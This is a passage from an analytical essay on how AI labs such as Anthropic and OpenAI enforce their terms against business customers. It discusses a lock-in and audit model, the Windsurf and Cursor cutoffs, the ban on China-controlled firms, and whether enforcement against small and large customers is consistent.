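|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no independent audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Lower switching costs, no independent audit | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Lower switching costs and an independent audit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

An audit strength of about 0.42 would bring expected harm to zero at any switching cost, because independent auditors can find evidence without help from the vendor or the customer. Solving the two equations with free switching and no audit still gives an expected harm of 0.21, so in this example lock-in makes a vendor's neglect worse but doesn't cause all of it.

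The result depends heavily on the assumption that switching costs reduce what a customer can recover. A customer with a well-written contract might win damages in court without threatening to leave. In the model, monitoring also produces only evidence and never prevents harm directly, whereas a hospital that noticed an AI system misreading scans would stop using it for scans. The model also assumes that the vendor has no competitors and no reputation to protect, and that the two sides deal with each other only once. Burnat and Davidson acknowledge most of these simplifications and present the numbers as an illustration, not an estimate.

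The model is about harm from the vendor's own product, so it can't predict whether a lab will enforce a ban on surveillance. But it suggests that a customer could stay bound by a lab's safety terms while the lab's testing and filters got worse.

A similar argument might apply to enforcement when the lab depends on the customer. A lab that can't risk losing a customer gains little from discovering that the customer has broken its terms, so it has less reason to check. Burnat and Davidson don't make this argument, and it would need its own evidence.

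### Windsurf and Cursor

The best-known case of a lab cutting off a dependent business customer had little to do with safety. Windsurf, a startup that made an AI coding tool, recommended Claude to its users. In June 2025, Anthropic ended almost all of Windsurf's direct access to the Claude 3 models with less than a week's notice, days after news leaked that OpenAI planned to buy the startup for $3 billion (The Decoder, *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*, 2025). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained, "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI."

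Kaplan also mentioned a shortage of computing power. Windsurf had already said it was always willing to pay for capacity. The shortage may have been real, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic singled out Windsurf. The American Bazaar reported that competing tools such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot seemed to have direct access to Claude 4 on launch day, while Windsurf had none.

After Anthropic cut off Windsurf because of OpenAI's bid to buy it, Windsurf stayed in business by offering Google's Gemini at a discount and letting users connect their own Anthropic accounts. OpenAI's bid then failed. Google hired Windsurf's leaders and licensed its technology, and Cognition, another coding company, took over much of the rest, as *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* describes.

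The episode alarmed Cursor, which depended on Anthropic even more visibly. An employee familiar with the figures said Cursor had once provided 40 to 50% of Anthropic's revenue, according to 鲍's article *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Anthropic had since launched a competing product, Claude Code, after privately assuring Cursor's managers that it was mostly a research project. In January 2026 Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, told an urgent staff meeting that the company had to build its own models. It began with an open model from the Chinese lab Moonshot.

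Cursor might have done this anyway, since Claude Code was taking its users and Claude was expensive. But when a lab cuts off one dependent customer, the others see that they should prepare for the same, which reduces the lab's power over them.

In August 2026 SpaceX, which also owns the rival lab xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would end its contract with Cursor, proposing 12 November as the shutoff date, and would withhold future models, including Astra. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

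OpenAI did not accuse Cursor itself of breaking any rule. Its safety-related reason was that more capable models made OpenAI more accountable for how customers used them. But Reuters' *OpenAI To Cut off AI Models For Spacex-Owned Cursor* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Musk were also bitter rivals who had just fought a trial over his $150 billion lawsuit. Musk's admission gave OpenAI some basis for distrust, but OpenAI also had an obvious commercial reason not to help a competitor. Its statement can't show which mattered more.

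OpenAI had little power over Cursor by then. Truell said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic (鲍, *OpenAI断供Cursor引爆编程AI洗牌*). Cursor had already released a model with SpaceX's AI division (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). Developers could also use OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own accounts, though not for every feature (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*).

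A more dependent customer would have had little legal protection in Europe. Constantin notes that the EU's cloud switching rules help customers who want to change providers, but not those whose provider ends their service.

After OpenAI announced that it would cut off Cursor, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布将断供 Cursor 后，Anthropic 称继续增加算力支持 Cursor* (2026). He also mentioned Anthropic's existing partnership with SpaceX and looked forward to further cooperation. Anthropic was glad to supply Cursor even though a rival lab's parent company already owned it. Fourteen months earlier, Anthropic had thought it odd to supply a coding tool that a rival lab might buy.

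### Companies controlled from China

Anthropic has also turned away paying customers for reasons of national policy. Its terms already barred use from China, but Chinese companies were getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic extended the ban to any organization controlled from a region where it doesn't offer its services, including companies more than 50% owned by firms based there. The Decoder reported that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be affected.

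In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force these customers to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It also worried about distillation, the training of a new model on an existing model's answers. Distillation is a commercial threat as well as a security risk, because it helps competitors catch up cheaply.

Anthropic's ban on China-controlled firms could affect revenue "in the hundreds of millions", according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025). Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reported that an Anthropic executive discussed the cost with the Financial Times. A $200 million loss would equal the most that the Pentagon agreement could have paid over two years, and about 4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. The estimate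 is good evidence that Anthropic will give up substantial revenue for a rule it believes in, although it was a forecast and Anthropic had a reason to make its sacrifice look large.

Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned firms is weaker evidence about how it would treat a customer that misused Claude. The company can often check who owns a customer without reading any prompts, whereas proving misuse usually requires seeing what the customer did. The ban also fitted US policy. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) noted that Amodei had publicly advocated technology sanctions on China. In the bargaining model, the penalty P for holding firm was close to zero, because the US government, which had the most power over Anthropic, had no reason to object. Anthropic took a much larger risk when it refused the Pentagon five months later.

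### Accounts banned for misuse

Anthropic's bans on the Iran-linked account and the commercial spying platform are much clearer examples of safety enforcement. Both customers used Anthropic's own service, and neither is known to have been an important source of revenue.

According to Anthropic's figures, customers it had identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms brought in at least $1.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If each had paid $20 a month for a basic subscription, there would have been more than 9 million of them, nearly a quarter of Anthropic's roughly 40 million smaller customers. That seems too many, so much of the money probably came from customers who paid far more.

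This gives Anthropic a reason to be slow or lenient with big spenders. It doesn't prove that Anthropic tolerated their breaches, since it may have received much of the money before it discovered them.

OpenAI has started to make intermediaries do more of the enforcement. From 20 November 2026, it requires approval for services that give users direct access to its models, such as the routers that let developers switch between labs. These partners must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). The rule extends enforcement to users OpenAI may know little about. But because partners must police their own paying customers, they have the same conflict of interest that Amazon has when it reviews Claude's traffic.

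### Higher prices and weaker models

Labs also use their strong position to earn more. Large customers often promise to spend millions of dollars a year in return for a discount. *AI: Anthropic's Hard Cap vs OpenAI's Soft Touch* (Parekh, 2026) relays a report by The Information in which managers at three software companies said that Anthropic ends the discount once a customer reaches the usage limit in its contract. The customer must then negotiate a new agreement or pay more. OpenAI was cutting its prices at the time, so customers had an alternative. Charging more makes it harder for a lab to impose usage limits.

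A lab can also keep its best technology for its own products. In *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*, 龙 draws on another report by The Information to describe developers' fears that Anthropic and OpenAI will do this as they move into their customers' markets. For example, the design company Canva now competes with one of Anthropic's products.

Labs also have safety reasons to limit access. The Trump administration has pressed both companies to release some models in stages, with approval for each customer. Anthropic deliberately weakened Fable's cybersecurity abilities before selling it. But 龙 points out that a lab doesn't have to weaken the model in its own applications the same way. A restriction meant to stop hackers can therefore leave a business customer with a worse product than the lab's own. If Anthropic shut competitors out on purpose, it could face a major antitrust investigation.

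One way to judge a lab's motive is to check whether it applies the same restriction to customers that don't compete with it. Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled companies covers shipping firms as well as AI developers, so commercial rivalry can't be the whole explanation. Its treatment of Windsurf looks much more like ordinary competition, because Anthropic based its decision on who might own the company.

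### Small customers and large ones

The table groups the main cases by motive. Motives overlap, so the first column gives the one that best fits what the lab did.

| Motive | Case | Customer's size | What the lab did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Anthropic's misuse bans, 2026 | Individual accounts | Removed them |
| Safety | Anthropic's data retention requirement, 2026 | Many businesses, some very large | Dropped it within three months |
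| Safety | Anthropic's two bans at the Pentagon, 2026 | A huge institution that provided little of its revenue | Kept them and lost the customer |
| Commerce | Anthropic and Windsurf, 2025 | A startup with a reported price of $3 billion | Cut most direct access in under a week |
| Commerce, with a dispute over terms | OpenAI and Cursor, 2026 | A $60 billion company | Gave 76 days' notice and withheld new models |
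| National policy | Anthropic and Chinese-controlled companies, 2025 | Small firms and possibly technology giants | Barred them all |

A customer's importance to a lab's business seems to protect it more than its size does. Labs refused the Pentagon and SpaceX even though both are enormous. Anthropic gave up the Pentagon's small payments, but it changed its data rules when businesses that provided far more of its revenue complained.

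Anthropic's different treatment of Windsurf and Cursor suggests the same thing. Both companies made coding tools, and in both cases Anthropic might have ended up supplying a company with ties to a rival lab. It cut off Windsurf but courted Cursor, which was larger. However, Anthropic had less computing power to spare when it cut off Windsurf in 2025, OpenAI was a closer rival than xAI, and SpaceX was already Anthropic's partner. Any of these could explain the difference, even if Cursor's size didn't matter.

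Large customers also have contracts that protect them better. OpenAI says it typically relies on custom agreements with large partners, and its agreement with Cursor gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. If OpenAI had missed that deadline, it might have needed proof of a breach to end the agreement early. A person with a $20 subscription has no such protection. Labs may therefore act faster against small customers even when they are equally willing to act against large ones.

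Some evidence suggests that labs enforce safety terms more readily against small customers, but it is weak. No case in the table involves a lab suspending a major business customer for a proven safety breach. The closest example is from cloud computing, where Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit, but only after a newspaper exposed the unit's surveillance. However, labs have far more small customers than large ones, so most bans would fall on small customers even if labs treated everyone alike. Large companies also have compliance staff who may prevent breaches, and labs are likely to settle disputes with these companies privately.

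Labs could provide better evidence without naming customers by publishing, for each level of customer spending, how many safety breaches they found, how long they took to act, and how often they suspended customers instead of warning them. If large customers received more warnings and fewer suspensions than small ones for similar breaches, that would be much stronger evidence of favoritism than any of these cases.
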